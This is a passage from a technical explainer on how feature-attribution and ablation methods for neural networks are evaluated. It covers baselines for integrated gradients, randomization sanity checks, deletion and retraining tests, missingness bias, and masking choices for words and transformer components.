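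When an input is identical to its baseline, the difference between them is zero at every feature, and so is every attribution score. Suppose a researcher tests integrated gradients on a black image and leaves the baseline at its usual setting, which is also black. The heatmap will be empty whatever the network computes, even if its weights are random. Because the method can't fail this negative control, passing it is not evidence that the method works.

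A usable null input has to differ from the baseline, as a grey image differs from a black one. The attribution scores have to add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. If both outputs for "cat" are near zero, the attributions must also sum to nearly zero, but large positive and negative scores can cancel out, so a heatmap that ignores the signs could still show a clear pattern.

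### Pixels that match the baseline

The same multiplication by *xᵢ − x′ᵢ* is a problem in ordinary images, because any pixel that has the same colour as the baseline gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, for example, integrated gradients can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale.

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues trained a network to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of harmless skin lesion. Very dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, so the darkest pixels may be some of the best evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers worked out from the attribution formula that a black baseline would give those pixels scores close to zero, so they used random noise instead.

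*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a similar example with medical records. A network has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's blood sugar is recorded as 0. If the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction that the patient is at high risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this behaviour follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing information. If black means that nothing is there, a black pixel should get no credit. It is a mistake to use a black baseline for images in which black pixels carry information.

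### What each baseline treats as missing

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to black, and each amounts to a different assumption about what it means for something to be missing.

| Baseline | What counts as missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Brightness | Dark objects get little or no credit |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail | Smooth areas get little credit, and large shapes remain |
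| Random noise | Any relation between neighbouring pixels | Unlike a photo, and some pixels match by chance |
| Average training image | Any departure from the average | Often close to plain grey, so grey pixels get little credit |
| Maximum-entropy input | Evidence that favours one answer, according to the network | May contain patterns of its own |
| Many training images in turn | Whatever distinguishes this input from other inputs | The other images contain objects too |
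| Counterfactual | Only the property in question, such as a disease | Someone has to generate it, and may do so badly |

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the most direct solution to the colour problem, giving each pixel the value furthest from its real one. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but the baseline contains an outline of the original object and no longer represents missing information.

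A single noise image has the colour problem in a milder form, because some of its pixels will happen to be close to the real ones. Averaging the scores over many noise images reduces this. The same approach works with real images. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which uses randomly chosen training examples as baselines and averages the results:

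*expected gradient for pixel i = average over training images x′ of IGᵢ(x, x′)*

Averaging attributions over baselines drawn from the training set is different from using the average training image as a single baseline. Suppose the function is *x₁·x₂*, the training set consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the input is (1, 1). The two baselines give each variable attributions of 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25. Using the average training point, (0.5, 0.5), as the baseline gives each variable 0.375. The network's response to an average image may differ from the average of its responses to the individual images.

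Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark scores, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, but mostly by only about 2%. The scores are close variants of one another, so they are weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be.

Training images are more ordinary baselines than black or noise images, but with any baseline, integrated gradients also uses the gradients at images between the baseline and the input. These intermediate images may still be unusual. For example, the midpoint between a photo of a dog and a photo of a boat looks like a double exposure, which is unlikely to appear in the training data.

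Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that researchers have confused three kinds of neutrality. Black images and noise look uninformative to people, and an average input is uninformative relative to the data, but any of these could still be informative to the network. Tan's baseline is the input for which the network's output probabilities have the highest entropy, meaning they are as close to equal as possible. Given this baseline, a handwritten-digit classifier would assign each digit a probability of about 10%.

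Tan tested the idea on small artificial data sets, where the features that determined the label were known. The baselines that gave the most accurate attributions were close to those with the highest entropy. The evidence from real digits is less direct because nobody knows the correct attributions. Tan used a combination of several attribution methods as the standard, and those methods may share errors. In both experiments the baseline was a single value repeated for every feature. A search that can change each pixel separately may find an image that gives equal probabilities but is full of patterns, much like the altered microscope photo that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about.

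Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the network's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. Such a test has to define what a missing pixel is, so it can favour a baseline that uses the same definition.

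### Counterfactual baselines in medicine

Some diseases consist of something being absent. For example, doctors diagnose some disorders of the oesophagus when recordings of pressure during swallowing lack the normal pressure waves. The recordings have low values where the waves are missing, so a baseline of zeros matches those regions and hides the evidence of disease.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard called semantic missingness. The baseline must give a near-neutral score for the disease, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. The result is a counterfactual image of what the patient's scan might look like without the disease.

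They generated these pictures in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. They adjusted the code until the classifier labelled the reconstruction healthy. The second used a diffusion model, which added noise to the scan and then removed it while steering towards healthy images, without feedback from the classifier.

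The researchers tested both on pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, with experts' outlines of the diseased regions as the standard. One of their measures was the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outlined region, so lower is better. The results, in percent, were:

| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 85 | 92 | 65 |
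| Ones (white) | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Uniform noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| Training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Counterfactual (VAE) | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |

The counterfactuals did clearly better on the pressure recordings and somewhat better on the brain scans. On chest X-rays, the blurred baseline was nearly as good, and it was slightly better than the VAE. The order of the other baselines varied across data sets. For instance, training images did better than a black baseline on the pressure recordings but were 10 points worse on the brain scans. The best result still left 60% of the attribution outside the outline.

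These numbers don't directly measure accuracy, because the score is based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the region that experts outlined. The study's own results give some reason to doubt this. The researchers took the map from the black baseline, deleted everything outside the outline, and removed pixels from the scans in the order of the remaining scores. The classifier's confidence should have fallen quickly, but it didn't on any of the three data sets. Either the classifier was using information from elsewhere in the image, in which case some of the attribution outside the outline is correct, or the replacement pixels disrupted it in other ways.

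A counterfactual baseline also has an advantage that doesn't depend on the classifier. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the baseline differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all the attribution falls on those pixels. This follows from the multiplication by *xᵢ − x′ᵢ*, so it would also hold for a classifier with random weights. A map could therefore highlight the disease because the generator located it, regardless of what the classifier learned.

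One comparison in the study partly answers this worry. When the map was just the difference between the scan and its VAE counterfactual, without the classifier's gradients, 87%, 97% and 89% of the attribution fell outside the outline on the three data sets. Integrated gradients with the same counterfactual reduced this to 72%, 88% and 61%, so the gradients contributed a good deal. Repeating the comparison with a random network would show how much of that contribution depends on training.

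### Assumptions besides the baseline

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey that treats randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient, includes a taxonomy that places the baseline among five choices that define an attribution method:

- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference is the baseline, or a set of baselines.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input.
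- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs the method tries.
- The conservation rule determines how a method passes credit backwards through the layers.

Not every method involves all five. The survey's main claim is that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should publish these choices along with their heatmaps. This would help explain why methods disagree so often. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they ranked the features identically.

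The path from the baseline to the input can affect the scores even when the baseline is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of *min(x₁, x₂)*, the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, *x₁* is always the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. Another method, from economics, changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders. It gives each input half the credit, because the output rises only when the second input changes, whichever that is. Both sets of scores add up to 1.

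### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether attributions change when nothing about the network's behaviour does. (A saliency map is another name for an attribution heatmap.) They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The second network had the same weights, and the researchers adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift exactly:

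*new constant = old constant − w·m*

Here *w* is the weights and *m* is the shift. The two networks give the same answer and have the same gradients for every digit, so a method that explains a network's behaviour should produce the same map for both.

A network with one pixel and a weight of 2 illustrates the effect. In the original network, the pixel is 0.5 and the constant is 0. After the pixel is shifted by −1, it is −0.5 and the constant is 2.

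| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 1 |

The experiment with digits gave the same pattern. The plain gradient gave the same map for both networks, and so did guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. Multiplying the gradient by the input and using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same map, because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value, which moved with the shift.

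Kindermans and colleagues then found shifts for which the black baseline also failed. When they added a faint checkerboard to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. One method they tested was unaffected because it calculates its reference point from how the data vary, which a constant shift doesn't change.

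Tan objects that the comparison is unfair because the researchers shifted the images but not the zero baseline. Zero is black in the original network but white in the shifted one, so the two maps measure contributions against different pictures. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks. The formula implies that this also works for the checkerboard if the baseline includes it, because the differences between input and baseline, and the gradients along the line between them, are then unchanged.

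The objection is right about the mathematics, but researchers may still use a different baseline from the one they have in mind if they don't check how their software prepares the images. Zero is a common default baseline, and it can represent black, white or, if the software subtracts the average colour first, something close to grey.

### Randomizing the weights

A more influential test replaces the network instead of changing the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if the map looks the same after that learning has been erased. This null network control is one of the two checks that, according to Leavitt and Morcos, many attribution methods fail.

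The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and made new maps at each stage. They also ran the test on smaller networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared each map with the original using measures of visual similarity and the rank correlation between pixel scores, calculated with and without the scores' signs.

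| Method | Result as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight broad regions | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM, a combination of the two | Barely changed |
| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | Signs changed almost at once, but the maps looked similar |

A second experiment in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training examples. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, as it would for a network that could recognize it.

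The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to explain why. It slides one small random filter over an image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. In an area of uniform colour, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the filter is active on one side and may be inactive on the other, so the gradient changes. The edges therefore show up in the map even though the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

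The baseline can explain why integrated gradients still show the shape of a digit when the network's weights are random. If the network is a weighted sum, *F(x) = w·x*, the score for each pixel is *(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ*, where *x′* is the baseline. With a black baseline, the map is the original image multiplied by noise. The digit's black background gets scores of zero and its strokes get random scores, so its shape remains visible.

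### Objections to the randomization test

The first objection came before the full study, in response to an early workshop version. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that maps from random and trained networks looked similar and were also similar by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that, for their method, both findings resulted from how the maps were analyzed.

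Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get a score of zero from every network, trained or random, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two unrelated lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. The workshop analysis also discarded the signs of the scores, so a pixel that counted for an answer looked the same as one that counted against it.

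Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. Without the signs, but counting only the pixels that weren't black, it fell to about 0.4. It couldn't be expected to fall further, because both maps are still multiplied by the brightness of the image. Multiplying the digits by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that this evidence didn't show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

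Adebayo and colleagues responded in the full study by reporting the correlations both with and without the signs of the attributions. They confirmed that the signed correlation for integrated gradients drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. But they maintained that people look at heatmaps, and that the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need better ways to display attributions. The scores from integrated gradients do depend on what the network learned, but someone looking at an unsigned heatmap may not be able to tell.

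A different objection is that the correct maps for a trained network and a random one might be similar. Sturmfels and colleagues made a version of MNIST with noise scattered over each image, and set the brightness of the noise according to the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and its expected gradients map looked just like that of a random network. The correct map for the trained network was scattered noise, since the noise encoded the digit, yet the method failed by the standard of the randomization test.

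*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that ordinary images can have the same problem. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so similar maps from the two networks are weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photos often have a single object in the centre, which may have a similar effect.

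They therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photos for a random network and for a network with only general training on ImageNet, but only the espresso for the network trained on the task. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. The maps for each network highlighted the object it was trained to identify.

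Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but now passed, so its maps can depend on what a network has learned. This doesn't show that they did for the ImageNet classifier, where the maps barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld also present their results mainly as example images. They accept that a method whose output doesn't depend on the network is useless for explaining it, but they are concerned that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass when the task is suitable.

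To pass, a method only has to produce a different map when the network's weights change. A method that turned the weights into random dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. The paired photos are a more demanding test because they include a positive control. The researchers know which photo determines the label, so they can check both that the map changes and that it ends up in the right place.

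## Masking part of an input

Nobody knows which parts of an ordinary input a network relied on, unlike with Yona and Greenfeld's paired photos. Researchers therefore often check a heatmap by masking the parts it ranks highest and measuring how much the network's output changes.

### The deletion test

This check is called a deletion test, and it has four steps:

1. Rank the parts of the input (pixels, patches or words) by their attribution scores.
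2. Mask the highest-ranked parts, for example the top 10%, then 20%, and so on.
3. Measure how far the network's score for its original answer drops at each stage.
4. Repeat the process with the same number of parts chosen at random.

If the score drops faster than it does with random masking, the heatmap highlights parts that affect the output. Some versions keep the top-ranked parts and mask everything else, so the score should stay high if the heatmap is good.

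Random masking is the negative control, and it can change whether an explanation passes. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested which of their written reasoning steps language models depended on. It judged each explanation by the raw drop in score and by its win rate, the share of random selections that it beats. The two verdicts disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the explanation passed on the raw drop but not on the win rate. In one case the raw score was 0.95 out of 1, but the explanation beat only 19% of random selections, because removing almost any steps would have damaged the output.

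The deletion test assumes that a mask only removes information. But a network can also respond to the black squares themselves, and a photo with black squares is unlike the photos it was trained on. The random control helps because both versions of the photo have the same number of black squares. The test still fails if the squares disrupt the network so much that their positions hardly matter.

### Missingness bias

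Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this happens with a widely used image classifier. They compared ResNet-50 and ViT-S, two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which turns each 16×16-pixel patch into a token.

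The researchers removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photos. For ResNet-50, they coloured the patches black. For ViT-S, they dropped the patches' tokens before the first attention layer, so the network processed fewer tokens instead of an image with blacked-out patches. Dropping tokens this early also avoids the problem of background patches that store information about the whole image, because the patches haven't exchanged information yet.

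Removing a random half of each photo shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. ViT-S's predictions remained spread roughly evenly over the classes.

ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the researchers first removed the patches that looked least important. Once a quarter of the photo was gone, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. When ViT-S changed its answer, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

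Patches filled with the data set's average colour or with random colours gave results similar to black patches. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't remove all the information, since people could still roughly recognize a photo that was blurred all over. ViT-S was much less biased than ResNet-50 even with black patches, and dropping the patches' tokens reduced the bias further.

Transformers can still make serious errors when image patches are blacked out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the answer changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. A method that scores regions by masking them could attribute the diagnosis to those irrelevant parts.

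### LIME under eight mask colours

LIME is one such method. It makes many copies of an image with random regions masked, runs the network on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

*network's score ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …*

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if region *i* is visible and 0 if it is masked, and *b* is a constant. The weight *wᵢ* is the importance of region *i*. Nearly all the copies contain masks, so missingness bias can affect every weight.

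Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 copies per image and eight mask colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. They compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones did, even though the network and the photo were the same. The explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because its masked patches were dropped as tokens, so the mask colour had no effect. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that they were right.

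The researchers then put four sets of explanations through a deletion test on each network:

- LIME explanations made for that network
- LIME explanations made for a copy of it trained from a different random start
- LIME explanations made for the other type of network
- random explanations

On ResNet-50, all four changed the network's answers at about the same rate. The black patches did so much damage that the test couldn't have distinguished good explanations from bad ones, so this result doesn't show that LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 were bad.

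On ViT-S, the network's own explanations changed its answers fastest, followed by those made for its copy. The ResNet-50 explanations and the random ones had little effect. An explanation made for one network should suit it better than an explanation made for another, so this order is a rough positive control for the test. LIME and the test both dropped tokens, which could favour LIME over random explanations. This similarity can't explain why the network's own explanations worked better than those made for its copy, since LIME dropped tokens for both.

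### Making masked inputs ordinary

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce missingness bias, and all of them have costs.

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Drop the tokens | Needs a network that accepts gaps, and the missing positions still show the mask's shape |
| Train the network with masked inputs | Requires more training, and the explanation describes the new network |
| Fill the gap with plausible content | The filling can restore the evidence or add new evidence |
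| Correct the network's outputs | The correction can hide a real loss of evidence |
| Remove and retrain | Requires many new networks, none of which is the original |

Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The deletion test could then distinguish the four sets of explanations, and the network's own explanations scored best. Similar training made little difference to ViT-S.

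Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) applied the same idea to text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For every training text, they added a copy with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets.

They also argue that off-distribution masks are a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned. Suppose a network is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, with no mask tokens in its training data. Any explanation that masks the word depends on the network's output for the mask token, and that output depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings. They reject the usual account of the problem, that nobody can tell whether the mask or the missing information caused a drop, because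 for a given trained network the drop came from replacing the features.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes much less computation. They leave the network unchanged and replace its scores for the possible answers, *z*, with *Wz + b*. They choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected answers for masked inputs match the original answers for the complete inputs. This often reduced missingness bias more than further training did, and it also works on language models.

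The weakness of this approach is that the training target is still "tumor" even when a mask covers the tumour, which should make the network less confident that there is one. The measure of bias also compares only how often each answer occurs overall, so a correction could score well by giving each answer at the right rate, even if it gives them for the wrong scans. Accuracy on masked inputs did improve, which makes this less of a worry.

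Filling the masked area with plausible content causes a similar problem. If a researcher masks a dog's nose and an image generator paints in another nose, the picture looks ordinary but still contains a nose. The deletion test would then suggest that the nose didn't matter, even if the model relied on it.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that requires more computation, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They made a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps are good, the new networks should be much less accurate.

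The researchers had a strong reason to retrain networks on masked images. ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on complete ImageNet photos. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held a lot of information, and most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with the masks.

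The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients are popular methods, but in ROAR they did no better than random pixels or an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets.

But ROAR tests whether any network can still learn the task from the altered images, so it measures a property of the data. Suppose that two pixels, A and B, each reveal the label perfectly, and the original network uses only A. The correct heatmap gives all the credit to A. When the researcher removes A, the new network learns to use B and its accuracy stays at 100%, so the correct heatmap looks worthless.

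Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network differs from the original and that duplicated information can hide the effect of removing pixels. They reply that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. Masking different shares of the image should also show when all the copies of the information are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) is less favourable, arguing that ROAR mostly measures how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

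*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that a drop in accuracy can be misleading too. Blurring a heatmap uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about the network. Yet blurring the heatmaps before using them improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The likely reason is that blurring makes the masks clumpier. To show the effect of clumping, the researchers trained networks on bird photos after masking either random scattered pixels or one random rectangle. Neither mask depended on a network, but accuracy, in percent, was very different:

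| Share of image masked | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing rectangle. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels, so some of those two methods' advantage may come from the shape of their masks. Scattered random pixels are too weak a control for a clumpy heatmap. A heatmap from a different photo would be a fairer control, because its mask would be similarly clumpy.

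### When the shape of the mask gives away the answer

A mask can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the mask covers it. A network retrained on the masked images can learn that a mask on the left means "left", so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

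They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of object, to measure how much masks reveal. They turned the heatmaps into masks that recorded which pixels ranked highest but not their values, then trained a network on the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos and 10% for guessing.

All the original image content was gone, so the network must have relied on the shape of the masks. Those shapes contained information about the class because the heatmaps came from a network that had already learned to recognize the objects. High accuracy on masked images therefore does not by itself show that the visible pixels contain the evidence.

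The same problem could arise with masks drawn by hand. Suppose a researcher blacks out the lungs in chest X-rays and a classifier still detects lung disease. It might be using something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner, but if the black areas follow each patient's lungs, their outline may still show a collapsed lung. Training a classifier on the outlines alone would show how much they reveal. The researcher could also cover the same large rectangle in every X-ray, so the shape can't vary with the disease.

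Rong and colleagues tried to make masks harder to detect. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each masked pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If some neighbours are masked too, the method solves for all the missing values together.

The new filling made the results much more consistent. A good attribution method should do well whether researchers remove the most important pixels first or the least important. The correlation between the rankings of eight methods under these two tests rose from −0.01 with a fixed colour as the mask to 0.61 with the new filling. When researchers removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84.

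Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Without retraining, the test uses the original network, and testing one method takes 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Researchers still use ROAD, for instance in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). But ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of clumpy masks. Song and colleagues found that blurring the heatmaps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

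### Masking words

A researcher can mask a word in a text by deleting it, but deletion makes the text shorter, moves the later words to new positions, and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Other ways of masking a word also have problems.

| Mask | Keeps the length? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No | Positions and grammar change |
| Vector of zeros | Yes | No real word has this vector |
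| Average word vector | Yes | It is more typical, but still not a real word |
| Padding token | Yes | Language models rarely process it in training |
| Words from other texts | Yes | The new words may carry evidence of their own |

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found that replacing a feature with its average value changed predictions about as much as replacing it with values sampled from the data. Replacing it with zeros changed predictions more, which suggests that zeros do more than remove the feature's information. The researchers chose averages, which also take less computation than repeated sampling and give the same result every time.

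Recent studies of language models use different masks. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words with padding tokens, *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the token that marks the end of a text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the words in place but blocks the model's attention to them, so that no positions change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the choice of mask and that comparisons should use the same one.

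Basu and Chakraborty give an example of how the choice affects a result. A model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72. With an empty review in the same prompt, it is 0.50. The share of the original signal that the two words preserve is:

*(0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79*

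If the researcher instead replaces the other words with words from other reviews, the score is 0.61 and the share falls to 0.39. The explanation's win rate against random selections falls from 92% to 68%.

Masks made a much larger difference when Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews. They kept the top-ranked 20% of tokens and deleted or masked the rest. The win rates, in percent, were:

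| Mask | Explanations from attention | Explanations from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8 | 52.8 |
| Unknown-word token | 12.9 | 22.0 |
| Padding token | 13.4 | 21.6 |

A win rate of 50% is no better than chance, so the explanations look slightly useful with deletion and far worse than random with padding. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low numbers to the masks, which produced degenerate output. Their formula may also lower the win rate, because it counts a tie as a loss. If the padding disrupted GPT-2 so badly that it gave nearly the same output whichever words were left, ties would lower the win rate even if the explanations were no worse than random.

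They therefore used deletion and replacement words for the main study of seven language models. The two sometimes gave opposite results. When Llama 3.2 judged how two sentences were related, its attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement words. On long film reviews, replacement words gave the higher rate, 91.8% compared with 71.3%. For Qwen on the sentence task, the rates were almost identical, 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of mask and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

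With deletion, 18 of their 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%. They describe these explanations as worse than random, but half of the 18 were within five percentage points of 50%, so some may have been no different from random.

Even with the same mask, a comparison can be unfair if one method keeps more words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and replace the rest with zeros. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.2, the first keeps about 12 words of a 20-word text and the second keeps about 4. The first will usually preserve the model's output better, even if it ranks the words badly.

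Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. When they compared methods on Llama and Mistral models this way, no method was consistently best at finding words that were enough to preserve the output.

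## Reference values for ablation inside a network

Researchers can also mask parts of a network rather than its input. In a transformer, each attention head (which moves information between positions) and each MLP block (which processes one position at a time) adds a vector to a running total that later components take as input. To ablate a head, a researcher must replace its vector with a reference value, much as an attribution method replaces missing pixels with a baseline.

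### Six kinds of ablation

If *A(x)* is a component's activation on the input *x*, the six common kinds of ablation replace it as follows:

| Ablation | Replacement | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole output, including any constant part | Nothing |
| Mean | The average of *A* over a set of reference inputs | Whatever varies across the reference inputs | The average |
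| Resample | *A(x′)*, where *x′* is a random reference input | Whatever is specific to *x* | Whatever the reference inputs share |
| Counterfactual | *A(x\*)*, where *x\** is a copy of *x* with the relevant information changed | The effect of the changed information | Whatever *x* and *x\** share |
| Gaussian noise | *A(x)* plus random noise | Details that are small compared with the noise | Larger differences between inputs |
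| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | Whatever is specific to *x* | The best constant |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement contains no information about the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the counterfactual input shares most of its words with the original, and noise ablation is partial because the noise is added to the real activation. A common variant of noise ablation adds the noise to the input word vectors instead and uses the resulting activations.

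### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 5 + *s*, where *s* is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network's output is a copy of this number. The correct output is therefore 6 or 4. The squared errors after ablation are:

| Ablation | Error when *s* = +1 | Error when *s* = −1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36 | 16 | 26 |
| Mean (always 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
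| Resample (4 or 6 at random) | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual (opposite *s*) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

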